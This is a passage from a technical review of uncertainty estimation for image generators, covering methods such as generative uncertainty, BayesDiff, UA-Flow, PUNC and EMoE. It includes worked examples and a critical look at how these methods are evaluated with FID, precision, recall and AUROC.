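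Newer methods reduce the computation needed to obtain a likelihood. *Joint Distillation* trains a model that can produce both a sample and its likelihood in a few runs, and *Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps* (2026) develops the idea further for models of physical systems. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) estimate a picture's likelihood while the model generates it, with no extra computation, although the estimate is too high on average.

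A high likelihood does not mean that a picture is good. Karczewski and colleagues steered diffusion models towards the most probable pictures and got blurry images and cartoon-like drawings, even though the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Likelihood also had a 97% correlation with the size of the compressed image file. The test set included heavily blurred copies, which probably made the correlation stronger than it would be among ordinary photographs.

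The most probable outcome can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. In practice nobody would see that sequence, because there are vastly more sequences with about 600 heads. Similarly, a plain, blurry picture can be more probable than any particular detailed one, even if the model almost always produces detailed pictures.

Some image generators produce a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text, so they provide a probability for the picture. Franchi and colleagues point out that this probability is hard to interpret, because changing the brightness or contrast can alter it greatly without changing what the picture shows.

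A classifier's probability for a label is meant to be the chance that the label is right. The probability of one picture has no such meaning, because many other pictures may be just as good. What matters for abstention is the total probability of all acceptable pictures:

$$P(\text{acceptable}\mid y)=\int_{A(y)}p_\theta(x\mid y)\,dx$$

*A(y)* is the set of pictures that would satisfy prompt *y*. If a million pictures would satisfy it equally well, each may have a tiny probability even though the generator almost always produces one of them. One could estimate the total probability of *A(y)* by generating many pictures and calculating the fraction that are acceptable, but that requires a reliable way to check them.

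### Comparing pictures by meaning

To group pictures by meaning, a system needs a way to compare them. The simplest measure is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, but this can be large when the meaning is the same and small when it is different. Franchi and colleagues give the example of a zebra whose black and white stripes trade places. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every striped pixel changes by 1, but the picture still shows a zebra. If a prompt asks for seven candles, removing one from the picture might change only 1% of the pixels, which limits the average squared difference to 0.01, but the picture no longer fits the prompt.

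In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025), Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates based on pixel differences were uninformative, so they compare image embeddings, the vectors that an encoder such as CLIP produces. Franchi and colleagues instead have a vision-language model describe the image and compare its description with the prompt.

An uncertainty score that relies on an encoder or captioning model inherits that model's errors. If an encoder gives nearly the same vector to six candles and seven, the score cannot detect a miscount. If the prompt asks for seven candles and a captioning model describes six as seven, the wrong picture appears to match the prompt. Franchi and colleagues acknowledge that their captioning model may introduce such errors. A threshold chosen with one encoder or captioning model may also need to change if a developer switches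 to another.

Methods developed for image generators often do not transfer to text either. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) studies language models that write by gradually filling in masked text, and notes that their intermediate states are discrete tokens. Image methods usually work with continuous values, which can change by small amounts.

### What counts as an error in a picture

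Selective risk needs a definition of error. For a picture, there are at least three reasonable choices:

- A broken constraint, such as six candles when the prompt asked for seven. This is the easiest error to define, because the constraint is either met or not.
- A visible defect, such as a flame floating beside its candle. A viewer can often notice this without knowing the prompt.
- A poor match to the prompt as a whole, such as a cheerful birthday scene for "candles at a funeral". This is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how poor a match counts as an error.

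Image generators can produce attractive pictures that don't match the prompt. *EMoE* (Berry, Brando and colleagues, 2025) translated 10,000 English captions into Finnish and used both versions as prompts. On a scale of visual appeal from 1 to 10, the pictures from Finnish prompts scored 5.92 on average, slightly above the 5.74 for English ones. But their CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches the original English caption, was only 16.4, compared with 31.4 for English prompts, so a system that checked only visual appeal would have missed the problem.

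Users can also be satisfied with an image that doesn't meet part of the prompt. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025), 48 people rated pictures from 1 to 7 alongside prompts. One prompt asked for a woman with a raven on her head, but the researchers had made the picture with "raven" replaced by an invented word. The picture still received an average rating of 4.9, while a picture made from its full prompt received 4.6. The researchers note that the altered picture looked almost as if it could contain a raven. Another picture, made with "leaves and flowers" replaced in the same way, received only 2.6.

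### Variation within and between models

Since variety can be harmless, a better question is whether different plausible models would draw different things. Two models are both plausible if their weights fit the training data about equally well. Berry and colleagues use the law of total variance to separate the two sources of variation. For some measurable feature *x* of a picture, such as its brightness, the law states

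$$\operatorname{Var}(x\mid y,D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\operatorname{Var}(x\mid y,\theta)\big]}_{\text{within one model}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[x\mid y,\theta]\big)}_{\text{between models}}$$

where *D* is the training data. Variation within one model corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty, such as the many pictures that suit "an animal". Variation between models corresponds to epistemic uncertainty, because more training data would leave fewer plausible models that disagree.

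Suppose two models are equally plausible, and we rate how red the fruit in their pictures is, from 0 to 10. Both were trained on many pictures of apples but few of medlars, a small brown fruit. Each model produces its listed values equally often.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Within one model | Between models | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an apple" | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
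| "a medlar" | 2, 4 | 6, 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

For the medlar, the two models' averages are 3 and 7. Each is 2 away from the overall average of 5, so the variance between models is 2² = 4. Within each model, the values are 1 away from the model's average, so the variance is 1. The total variance is the same for both prompts, so pooling samples from the two models would make apples and medlars look equally uncertain.

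Sampling many images from a single model shows only the variation within that model. *Improved probabilistic regression using diffusion models* (2025) states that, for diffusion models in general, repeated sampling can estimate aleatoric uncertainty, but a standard model usually provides no estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, apply the same law to a single denoising step. Given the current noisy picture *x_t*, the DDPM formula leads to

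$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)=\tilde\beta_t I+b_t^2\,\operatorname{Cov}_\theta\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big)$$

where *β̃_t* is the variance of the fresh noise and *I* is the identity matrix. The fresh noise therefore adds the same variance at a given step whatever the model has learned. Only the variation in the denoiser's predictions across plausible weights reflects a lack of knowledge. Gupta and colleagues tested their method on synthetic time series, not pictures, but the formula applies to both.

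Models can all agree on a wrong picture. If every plausible model always draws six candles, both kinds of variation are zero, whether or not six is the right number. The law also compares only the models' averages. If one model always produced a redness of 5 and another produced 2 and 8 equally often, the variation between models would be zero because both average 5.

#### Holding the noise fixed

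If two models start from different noise, their pictures may differ because of the noise, the weights or both. Giving both models the same noise removes the first cause. Suppose one starting noise leads to a medlar with redness 2 from model A and 6 from model B, while another leads to 4 and 8. If both models use the same noise, the variance in redness between their pictures is 4 for either starting noise, which matches the variation between models in the table. If they use different noise, the redness values could be 4 and 6, with a variance of 1, or 2 and 8, with a variance of 9. If the generator adds fresh noise at each step, that noise must also be the same for both models.

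Comparing models at the same starting noise can still exaggerate epistemic uncertainty. Two models may generate the same range of apples but, from the same noise, one may generate a green apple and the other a red one. This disagreement does not reflect a lack of knowledge about apples in either model. Disagreement at fixed noise, averaged over many starting noises, is at least as large as the between-model term in the law of total variance.

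Finding several plausible models also takes a lot of compute. Berry and colleagues estimate that training a comparable group of diffusion models from scratch would take about 150,000 GPU-hours per model. Practical methods therefore make small changes to one model's weights or compare components it already contains.

### Where a system can decline

A language model can write "I don't know", but a plain image generator has no equivalent output. Its denoising steps always end in a picture, even if the prompt is meaningless or impossible. Simonen and colleagues gave Midjourney, a commercial image generator, 130 prompts it was unlikely to recognize, including invented names, misspelled words, web addresses, and Finnish and Tagalog words. They found ten "default images", such as a portrait of a woman with a bird on her head, that kept appearing for unrelated prompts. The prompts had passed Midjourney's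 content checks, which can block unsafe prompts but do not test whether the generator recognizes the words.

Agreement among samples would not reliably reveal these failures. The researchers used the same starting noise for all 130 prompts, and when they changed it, the same prompt produced different default images. Samples for one unknown word could therefore vary, just as valid pictures of an animal do.

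Since the generator cannot abstain, another part of the system must determine when to abstain. It can do this before sampling, after sampling, or in text that precedes the image.

A system can decide whether to abstain before sampling, using the prompt and possibly a brief check of how the generator processes it. Berry and colleagues compute their score after the first denoising step, when no picture exists yet. Abstaining at this point avoids most of the computation needed to generate an image. But the decision cannot take into account defects in the finished picture, or whether a difficult prompt would have happened to produce a good one.

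A decision after sampling can use the picture itself. For example, Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 pictures and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty, which is a coverage of 83%. The system pays for every picture it withholds, but it can also try again with new noise. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the system can recognize success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

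$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.5 of success, at least one of four attempts will succeed 94% of the time. If *p* is 0.02, this falls to 8%. A triangle with four corners is impossible, so *p* is 0 and no number of attempts will help.

The third option is to respond in text before making a picture. A separate language model, or a unified multimodal model that produces both text and pictures, can read the request first and explain why no picture would satisfy it, or ask what an unfamiliar word means. Simonen and colleagues recommend such clarifying questions. Many of the methods for training and steering language models apply here because the decision is text. But understanding a request doesn't guarantee the ability to draw it. For example, a language model may correctly judge that a picture of seven candles is possible and pass the request to a generator that always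 draws six.

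## Uncertainty about a single generated image

An image generator may turn a sample of noise into a picture of a dog with five legs. A system that could estimate the chance of such a defect could withhold the picture and try again with new noise. There is no correct picture to compare the result with, so most methods measure how unstable the result is. One approach keeps the same noise, changes the generator's weights slightly, and checks whether the new picture shows much the same thing. This assumes that a picture well supported by the training data will change little, while a malformed one will turn into something else.

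### Redrawing a picture with different weights

Jazbec and colleagues call this measure "generative uncertainty". It needs several plausible sets of weights, and the Laplace approximation supplies them from a single trained model. Training ends near the weights θ̂ that minimize the loss. If the loss rises steeply when a weight moves away from its trained value, the data determine that weight well. If the loss hardly rises, many values would fit about equally well. The Laplace approximation describes the plausible weights with a bell curve centred on the trained ones:

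$$q(\theta\mid D)=\mathcal{N}(\hat\theta,\Sigma),\qquad \Sigma=\big(\nabla^2\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta)\big)^{-1}$$

The second derivatives ∇²𝓛 measure how sharply the loss curves. Jazbec and colleagues ignore correlations between weights, so the variance of each weight is roughly 1 divided by its curvature. A curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and 10,000 gives 0.01. The method needs no retraining and varies only the last layer, which holds about 18,000 of the 500 million weights in UViT, one of the generators they tested.

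For a noise sample *z*, it works as follows:

1. Generate a picture from *z* with the trained weights. This is the picture that the user would receive.
2. Draw *M* sets of last-layer weights *θ₁, …, θ_M* from the bell curve.
3. Generate another picture from the same noise with each set.
4. Convert every picture, including the first, into a CLIP vector, $c_m=\text{CLIP}(g_{\theta_m}(z))$, where *g* is the generator.
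5. Compute the variance *v_j* of each entry *j* across the vectors.
6. Compute the entropy of a bell curve with those variances:

$$u(z)=\frac12\sum_j\ln\big(2\pi e\,(v_j+\sigma^2)\big)$$

The small constant σ² comes from what Jazbec and colleagues call a "semantic likelihood", a narrow bell curve placed around each picture's CLIP vector instead of around its pixels. The constant also keeps the logarithm finite when all the pictures have the same CLIP vector.

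Suppose the encoder produced vectors with only two entries, and σ² is 0.001. If the pictures from one noise sample nearly agree, with a variance of 0.0001 in each entry, the entropy is about −4.0 (the entropy of a bell curve can be negative). If the pictures from another sample differ more, with variances of 0.08 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.1. The system uses only the order of the entropies, so it would withhold the picture from the second sample first.

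Because only the weights vary, the score mainly reflects epistemic uncertainty, which is the between-model term in the law of total variance. The score can overstate this term, as can any comparison of models at fixed noise.

### Scores computed from pixels

Two earlier methods measure uncertainty for each pixel. Kou, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *BayesDiff*, also apply the Laplace approximation to the last layer, but they track a variance through the denoising steps instead of comparing finished pictures. For DDPM, with the constants from the previous section, the update is

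$$\operatorname{Var}(x_{t-1})=a_t^2\operatorname{Var}(x_t)-2a_tb_t\operatorname{Cov}(x_t,\epsilon_t)+b_t^2\operatorname{Var}(\epsilon_t)+\tilde\beta_t$$

The Laplace approximation gives Var(*ε_t*), the variance of the predicted noise. Estimating the covariance takes about ten extra runs of the denoiser at each update, so a faster version updates only at some steps. A picture's score is the sum of its final pixel variances. Gupta and colleagues object that this sum mixes the model's lack of knowledge with the ordinary randomness of sampling.

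De Vita and Belagiannis (2024), in *Diffusion Model Guided Sampling with Pixel-Wise Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, leave the weights alone. At a late denoising step, their method estimates the clean picture, adds fresh noise to it five times, and runs the denoiser on each noisy copy:

$$U_t=\operatorname{Var}_i\big(\epsilon_\theta(\hat x_t^{\,i},t)\big)$$

Here *x̂ₜⁱ* is the *i*-th noisy copy. Pixels where the five predictions differ get a high value. Adding up the values from four late steps takes 20 extra runs, compared with about 130 for BayesDiff.

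Scores that average per-pixel variance tend to respond more to clutter than to defects. Suppose a dog fills 20% of each of two pictures. In the first, the dog is well drawn and has a variance of 0.001 per pixel, but the dense foliage behind it has a variance of 0.01, so the average is 0.0082. In the second, the dog's face is malformed and the whole dog has a variance of 0.01, but the clear sky behind it has a variance of 0.0001, so the average is 0.0021. The good picture therefore gets about four times the uncertainty of the bad one. Foliage has a high variance because a tiny shift of a leaf changes many pixels without changing the content.

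Kou and colleagues report that high BayesDiff scores mark cluttered pictures, and present this as a way to find low-quality ones. Jazbec and colleagues found good pictures among those that BayesDiff rated most uncertain. When they computed their own score from pixels instead of CLIP vectors, it became as sensitive to backgrounds as BayesDiff. Using pixels therefore seems to cause at least a large part of the problem.

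One advantage of pixel scores is that they can show a user which part of a picture to inspect. *Risk-Aware Image Generation by Estimating and Propagating Uncertainty* presents a version of the generator Stable Diffusion for this purpose. But Jazbec and colleagues note that there is no principled way to test maps of these scores, and that most studies just display a few.

### FID, precision and recall

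Researchers usually test these scores by removing the most uncertain pictures and measuring whether the remaining set is better. The most common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A classifier called Inception-v3 converts each picture into 2,048 features. One bell curve, with mean *μ_r* and covariance *Σ_r*, describes the features of real pictures, and another, with *μ_g* and *Σ_g*, describes those of generated pictures. FID is the distance between the two curves:

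$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real pictures, and 0.5 and 0.8 in generated ones, FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. A lower FID is better. Both quality and variety affect FID, so removing good but unusual pictures can make it worse.

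Precision and recall measure image quality and diversity separately. Precision is the share of generated pictures that lie in the region of feature space occupied by real pictures. Recall is the share of real pictures that lie in the region occupied by generated ones. A generator that drew only excellent golden retrievers would have high precision and low recall.

### Keeping 10,000 of 12,000 pictures

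Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 pictures from randomly chosen ImageNet categories and, for each score, kept the 10,000 that scored best. They also tested two scores that compare a picture's features with those of 50,000 real pictures instead of estimating uncertainty. The realism score is high when a picture lies close to real pictures, and the rarity score is high when it lies in a sparsely populated part of the region real pictures occupy. The table gives the results for UViT and the FID for an older generator, ADM.

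| Selection | FID, UViT | Precision, UViT | Recall, UViT | FID, ADM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.46 | 60.9% | 73.8% | 11.31 |
| BayesDiff | 9.16 | 61.8% | 73.7% | 11.20 |
| Aleatoric method | 9.20 | 61.8% | 73.5% | 11.39 |
| Generative uncertainty | 7.89 | 64.1% | 71.9% | 10.14 |
| Realism score | 8.24 | 70.3% | 69.1% | 9.76 |
| Rarity score (lowest kept) | 8.37 | 67.2% | 67.8% | 10.09 |

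Generative uncertainty improved FID far more than either pixel method. It also gave a lower FID than the realism score on UViT, but not on ADM. The realism score had much higher precision on UViT, but that comparison favours the realism score because it selects images that lie near real ones, which is what precision measures. On ADM, keeping the images with the highest likelihood gave an FID of 11.86, worse than random selection.

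Generative uncertainty seems to provide information that the distance scores, realism and rarity, do not. Its rank correlation with realism on UViT was −0.27, compared with −0.85 between realism and rarity. Ranking images by generative uncertainty and realism together gave an FID of 7.60 on UViT and 9.54 on ADM, better than either score alone. Combining realism with rarity gave no such improvement.

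The lower recall means that filtering reduced variety. Jazbec and colleagues attribute this to some categories tending to produce more uncertain images and so losing more of them. A separate threshold for each category would keep the mix of categories unchanged, but it would also make the system release images from categories that the generator draws badly.

The two earlier papers each tested their method by keeping 50,000 of 60,000 images. On UViT, BayesDiff lowered FID from 7.24 to 6.81, and the aleatoric method lowered it from 7.88 to 7.80. De Vita and Belagiannis compared their filtered FIDs directly with those published for BayesDiff, even though random selection gave different FIDs in the two studies. On ADM with one sampler, for instance, their table lists BayesDiff at 8.45 and random selection at 8.21, which makes BayesDiff look worse than random selection, but random selection gave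 8.68 in Kou and colleagues' study. BayesDiff had the larger gain over its own study's baseline in three of the four settings that both papers cover.

### The cost of repeated sampling

Generating *M* extra pictures with *T* denoising steps each takes *M* × *T* extra runs of the network. Jazbec and colleagues used *M* = 5 and *T* = 50, which adds 250 runs to the 50 that the original picture needs. The system also uses these 300 runs on each picture it withholds. If it releases five-sixths of the pictures it checks, it needs 300 × 6/5 = 360 runs per released picture, about seven times as many as ordinary sampling.

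The method keeps most of its benefit with much less computation. It needs only one extra picture to compare with the original, and that picture can be rougher and made in fewer steps, since nobody will see it. With *M* = 1 and *T* = 25, the method adds only 25 runs, and the total per released picture falls to 90 runs. ADM's FID was then 10.36, compared with 10.14 for the full method and 11.31 for random selection, so the reduced version kept about four-fifths of the gain. The realism score takes even less computation because it needs no extra pictures, but it does need a collection of real pictures for comparison.

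### Tests on newer generators

Many recent generators use flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. The network learns a velocity that carries noise towards an image along a smooth path. Jazbec and colleagues applied their method to one such generator, and filtering lowered its FID from 11.80 to 10.48.

Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026), in *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, provide an independent comparison. They adapted all three methods to flow matching and tested them against their own, UA-Flow, which trains the network to predict its own errors. For each velocity entry *u*, the network outputs a prediction *ū* and a variance *s²*, and training minimizes

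$$\frac{(\bar u-u)^2}{2s^2}+\ln s$$

For a given average squared error, this loss is lowest when *s²* equals that error. UA-Flow then tracks the variance through the sampling steps, much as BayesDiff does.

Lao Beyer and Karaman compared uncertainty methods by generating 100,000 pictures per dataset and removing up to half. Neither BayesDiff nor the aleatoric method gave a consistent signal of quality. Generative uncertainty achieved a better (lower) FID than the basic form of UA-Flow. When UA-Flow's uncertainty was also measured with CLIP vectors, as in generative uncertainty, it achieved a lower FID than generative uncertainty on ImageNet but a higher one on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, this version of UA-Flow took 8.9 trillion operations per picture, compared with 31.4 trillion for generative uncertainty and 4.6 trillion for sampling alone.

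Higher aleatoric uncertainty may be a sign of a better picture rather than a worse one. Lao Beyer and Karaman divided pictures into small patches and found that patches more like real ones tended to have higher aleatoric uncertainty, with rank correlations between uncertainty and distance from real patches of −0.32 to −0.57. De Vita and Belagiannis write that their filtered set contained the 50,000 pictures with the highest uncertainty, although elsewhere they treat high uncertainty as a sign of artefacts. If their description of the filtered set is correct, a system should withhold pictures with low uncertainty, the opposite of what Jazbec and colleagues did in their comparison.

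#### Rare pictures

Lao Beyer and Karaman also found direct signs that filtering removes unusual pictures as well as bad ones. Generative uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.42 with a picture's distance from real pictures, and of 0.32 to 0.40 with its rarity. They calculated rarity only for pictures inside the region occupied by real ones, so many of the rare pictures were probably valid. Filtering by UA-Flow worsened FID on CIFAR-10, where it was already low. Kou and colleagues found higher recall among their most uncertain pictures. They suggest that for simple subjects such as faces, where nearly every generated picture is good, variety affects FID more than quality does.

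#### Uncertainty outside the last layer

An uncertainty score can also miss bad outputs. Gupta and colleagues argue that varying only the last layer ignores uncertainty from the rest of the network. They illustrate this with a diffusion model trained on points that form nine clusters on a grid. The model sometimes generates a point between two clusters, where there are no data. BayesDiff and a last-layer version of their own method, FLARE, gave such points low uncertainty. The full version of FLARE, which varies a random selection of weights from all layers, gave them high uncertainty. The equivalent in an image might be an animal halfway between a dog and a cat, but they did not test FLARE on images.

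### Error rates for individual pictures

FID and precision describe a set of pictures, so they do not give the selective risk, the share of released pictures that are defective. Suppose 1,000 of 12,000 pictures have a visible defect, a risk of 8.3%, and a filter withholds 2,000 pictures. The risk would fall to zero if those included all 1,000 defective pictures, but only to 6% if they included 400. FID could improve in both cases. The ImageNet tests also used category names instead of written prompts, so they cannot show whether a score detects pictures that violate a prompt, such as those with the wrong number of candles.

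Other kinds of output are easier to check. *Uncertainty Estimation for Molecular Diffusion Models* (2026) filtered generated molecules, which a program can test for chemical validity. Filtering by uncertainty raised the share of valid molecules and worked better than filtering by likelihood, while the share of distinct molecules fell by about 1%. Lao Beyer and Karaman tested UA-Flow on a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block into place, where each attempt clearly succeeds or fails. Stopping uncertain attempts reduced the failure rate from 37% to 22% at 37% coverage and to 9% at 12% coverage, so the system had to give up most attempts to become reliable.

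Some newer work predicts the quality of each image without estimating uncertainty. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) trained small networks to predict, from a generator's activations early in sampling, the score that an automatic judge would give the finished image. On FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator than ADM or UViT, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with one judge's scores and 0.78 with another's. A system could therefore abandon an unpromising image without running the remaining steps. On the older Stable Diffusion 2, the correlation was close to 1 for two judges. Such a high correlation so early in sampling may mean that these scores depend partly on the prompt, since some prompts are easier than others.

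The automatic judges can be wrong too, so even a perfect prediction of their scores would not give the defect rate. To measure that rate, people would have to label a sample of pictures as acceptable or defective. A developer could then draw a risk-coverage curve for any of these scores and certify a threshold as for a classifier.

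## Uncertainty about a prompt

Some prompts are likely to give a bad picture whatever noise the generator starts from. A generator that never learned what a medlar looks like will probably fail on the fifth attempt as well as the first. In these cases, scoring the prompt is more useful than scoring a single picture, because the system can decline before it uses computation on retries. The score should estimate 1 − P(acceptable | *y*), the probability that a random picture generated for prompt *y* is unacceptable.

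### Vague prompts and unfamiliar prompts

An image generator has epistemic uncertainty about a prompt when the prompt names something the model learned too little about in training. Franchi and colleagues give the example of Fumio Kishida, a former prime minister of Japan, whose face a model trained only on ImageNet would not have learned.

A prompt may also be unclear about what the user wants, which is aleatoric uncertainty. *FairQueue* (2024), a paper on fairness in image generation, lists three ways this can happen. A word may have two meanings, as in "a photo of a bat". The grammar may be unclear, as in "the mouse looks at the cat standing on rug", where either animal could be on the rug. Or the prompt may omit a detail, such as the exact hair colour in "a woman with light hair".

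A generator can draw an excellent picture from a vague prompt, but it may not be the picture the user wanted, and the picture alone would not make this apparent. Abstaining is a poor response to a vague prompt because the user could clarify it with one more sentence. Abstaining makes more sense for an unfamiliar prompt, because the user cannot supply the missing training data.

### Comparing a caption with the prompt

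Franchi and colleagues' captioning method, PUNC, tries to measure both kinds of uncertainty from a single picture by comparing its caption with the prompt.

The comparison uses precision and recall, which here apply to words and not to sets of pictures as in the previous section. Let *R* be the prompt, *C* the caption, and LCS the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. One version of the score, ROUGE-L, is

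$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{LCS}(C,R)}{|R|}\qquad\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{LCS}(C,R)}{|C|}$$

where |·| counts words. Suppose the prompt is "a red fox in snow" and the caption is "a fox in deep snow at night". They share "a fox in snow", so recall is 4/5 and precision is 4/7. Recall is below 1 because the caption lacks "red", which may mean that the generator failed to draw a red fox. Precision is below 1 because the caption adds "deep" and "at night", which the prompt left open. Low recall is therefore meant to indicate an unfamiliar prompt, and low precision a vague one. A second version, BERTScore, compares word vectors, so that "crimson" can partly match "red".

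The table shows how well ROUGE-L recall separated unfamiliar prompts from detailed descriptions of ordinary photographs, with each of three captioning models. The figures are average AUROCs over four generators, all from 2024 or earlier. The last column is for a competing method that adds noise to a picture, removes the noise and measures how much the pixels changed. That column covers only three of the generators, because the fourth produces a picture in a single step.

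| Unfamiliar prompts | PUNC with Molmo | PUNC with LLaVA-Next | PUNC with Llama 3.2 | Noising and redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope images | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Satellite and aerial images | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Textures | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

With Molmo, PUNC did much better than the rival on two of the three sets. With Llama 3.2 and the same generators, PUNC was close to chance on all three. In a later supplement, Franchi and colleagues acknowledge that performance varies significantly with the captioning model and propose averaging scores from several models. On the generator PixArt-Σ, averaging the BERTScore recall of three captioning models raised the AUROC for textures from 0.84 to 0.91, with smaller gains on the other two sets.

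These figures measure how well PUNC separates two sets of prompts, and nobody checked which pictures were bad. The two sets also differ in style, because GPT-4 wrote the ordinary descriptions and LLaVA-Next wrote the unfamiliar ones. Some of the difference in recall could come from wording that captions rarely repeat, such as a remark that a tissue sample was prepared for examination.

The results for vague prompts are even harder to interpret. ROUGE-L precision separated prompts such as "An image of a robin" from detailed descriptions with an AUROC of almost 1. But the shared sequence can't be longer than the prompt, so precision can't exceed |*R*|/|*C*|. If the caption has 50 words, a five-word prompt gets a precision of at most 10%, however well the image fits. Counting the words in the prompt would probably have separated them just as well, without generating any images.

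Misspelled prompts are a harder test, because they are about as long as the originals. ROUGE-L precision had an AUROC of 0.34 on them, so the misspelled prompts were usually rated less uncertain than the correct ones. BERTScore precision reached 0.74, but the published tables list identical BERTScore precision figures for Molmo and Llama 3.2, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

Recall and precision seem to respond to different things. In the supplement, BERTScore recall gave an AUROC 2.25 times as high as precision did for microscope prompts, but only 0.06 times as high for vague prompts. Caption length could again explain the low ratio for vague prompts, since a long caption easily contains every word of a short prompt.

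#### When the caption is wrong

PUNC inherits the captioning model's errors, which can be large. Franchi and colleagues tested Molmo on a small number of real photographs of politicians, asking whether each showed a named person. It recognized Kishida in only 33% of his photographs. If a generator drew him correctly nine times out of ten and Molmo recognized a third of those pictures, PUNC would detect him in only 30% of all the pictures and wrongly indicate that the generator could rarely draw him.

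The check could also make the opposite error and accept a generated picture of the wrong person. Molmo recognized every photograph of Olaf Scholz, the former German chancellor, but only 55% of the photographs it identified as Scholz showed him.

Franchi and colleagues then used Molmo to judge generated pictures, and report that the four generators drew Kishida successfully in 62% to 88% of cases. These rates are hard to reconcile with Molmo's 33% on real photographs. Generated pictures may exaggerate his features, or Molmo may have misidentified pictures of other people as him, so the figures do not establish how well the generators can reproduce his face.

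### Disagreement between experts

Berry and colleagues' method, EMoE, needs no caption and no finished picture. It works on generators with a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers exist in several versions, called experts. Normally a router chooses some of the experts for each prompt and mixes their outputs. EMoE keeps the outputs separate:

1. Choose one noise sample for the prompt.
2. At the first layer that has experts, start a separate path from each expert's output.
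3. Run each path through the first half of the denoiser, where later expert layers mix their outputs as usual.
4. Measure how much the paths differ at the middle of the network, during the first denoising step.

If *m_{i,d}* is the *d*-th activation on path *i*, the score is the average variance over all *D* = 81,920 activations:

$$U(y)=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\operatorname{Var}_i(m_{i,d})$$

Suppose one activation has the values 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 on four paths, which gives a variance of 0.0025. For another prompt, the values might be 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, with a variance of 0.08. All paths start from the same noise, so only the experts can cause differences between them. Checking a prompt this way and then generating one image took 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 seconds for generating the image alone.

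Berry and colleagues ran their main tests on a generator they assembled from four public models, including one specialized in realistic photographs and one in anime. These models may disagree because they specialize in different styles, even if all of them can depict the subject. Berry and colleagues therefore also tested four successive versions of Stable Diffusion and found that disagreement was still informative. But similar models are more likely to have the same gaps, which disagreement can't reveal.

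The earlier method DECU, by Berry, Brando and Meger (2024), trains an ensemble of diffusion models. According to Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, it estimates the mutual information between the output and the models' weights:

$$I(x;\theta\mid y)=H(x\mid y)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(x\mid y,\theta)\big]$$

Here *H* is entropy. The first term is the uncertainty when samples from all the models are pooled, and the second is the average uncertainty within each model. If one model always generates a dog and another always generates a cat, the pooled entropy is 0.69 nats and the entropy within each model is 0, so the mutual information is 0.69. If both models generate dogs and cats equally often, both terms are 0.69 and the mutual information is 0. DECU therefore also isolates disagreement between models, but unlike EMoE, it requires extra training.

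#### English prompts

Berry and colleagues scored 40,000 English captions for uncertainty, divided them into quarters by score and generated pictures for all of them. The table gives the mean CLIP score for each quarter and the Image Reward, which predicts how much people would like a picture given its prompt.

| Quarter | Mean CLIP score | Mean Image Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Least uncertain | 31.58 | 0.292 |
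| Second | 31.55 | 0.290 |
| Third | 31.41 | 0.273 |
| Most uncertain | 31.22 | 0.266 |

Both measures fall steadily, a pattern DECU did not show. But the CLIP score falls by only 0.36 points. If a system declined the most uncertain quarter of prompts, the average CLIP score of the remaining pictures would rise from 31.44 to 31.51. On 10,000 captions from another dataset, CC3M, the score fell by 0.50 points between the first and last quarters.

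With 40,000 prompts, even a tiny trend can be statistically significant, so significance is weak evidence of usefulness. Berry and colleagues also call the difference between the last two quarters a very large effect, because it is 1.18 times the spread they report, which is only about 0.16 points. If this were the spread across individual pictures, nearly all of them would have almost the same CLIP score, which is implausible. It is more likely the uncertainty in each average, in which case the effect on individual pictures is much smaller.

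#### Finnish prompts

Berry and colleagues tested Finnish prompts, which the generator mostly failed to follow. EMoE separated these from English prompts with an AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.571 for DECU and 0.543 for the entropy of the router's choice among experts.

Detecting a prompt's language is weaker evidence than detecting failed pictures. Ordinary language-detection software could separate Finnish from English almost perfectly without access to the generator, but it could not predict which English prompts will fail. EMoE may likewise respond to some feature of Finnish text that isn't directly related to picture quality. An AUROC of 0.739 also means that in about a quarter of random pairs of one Finnish and one English prompt, EMoE rated the English prompt as more uncertain.

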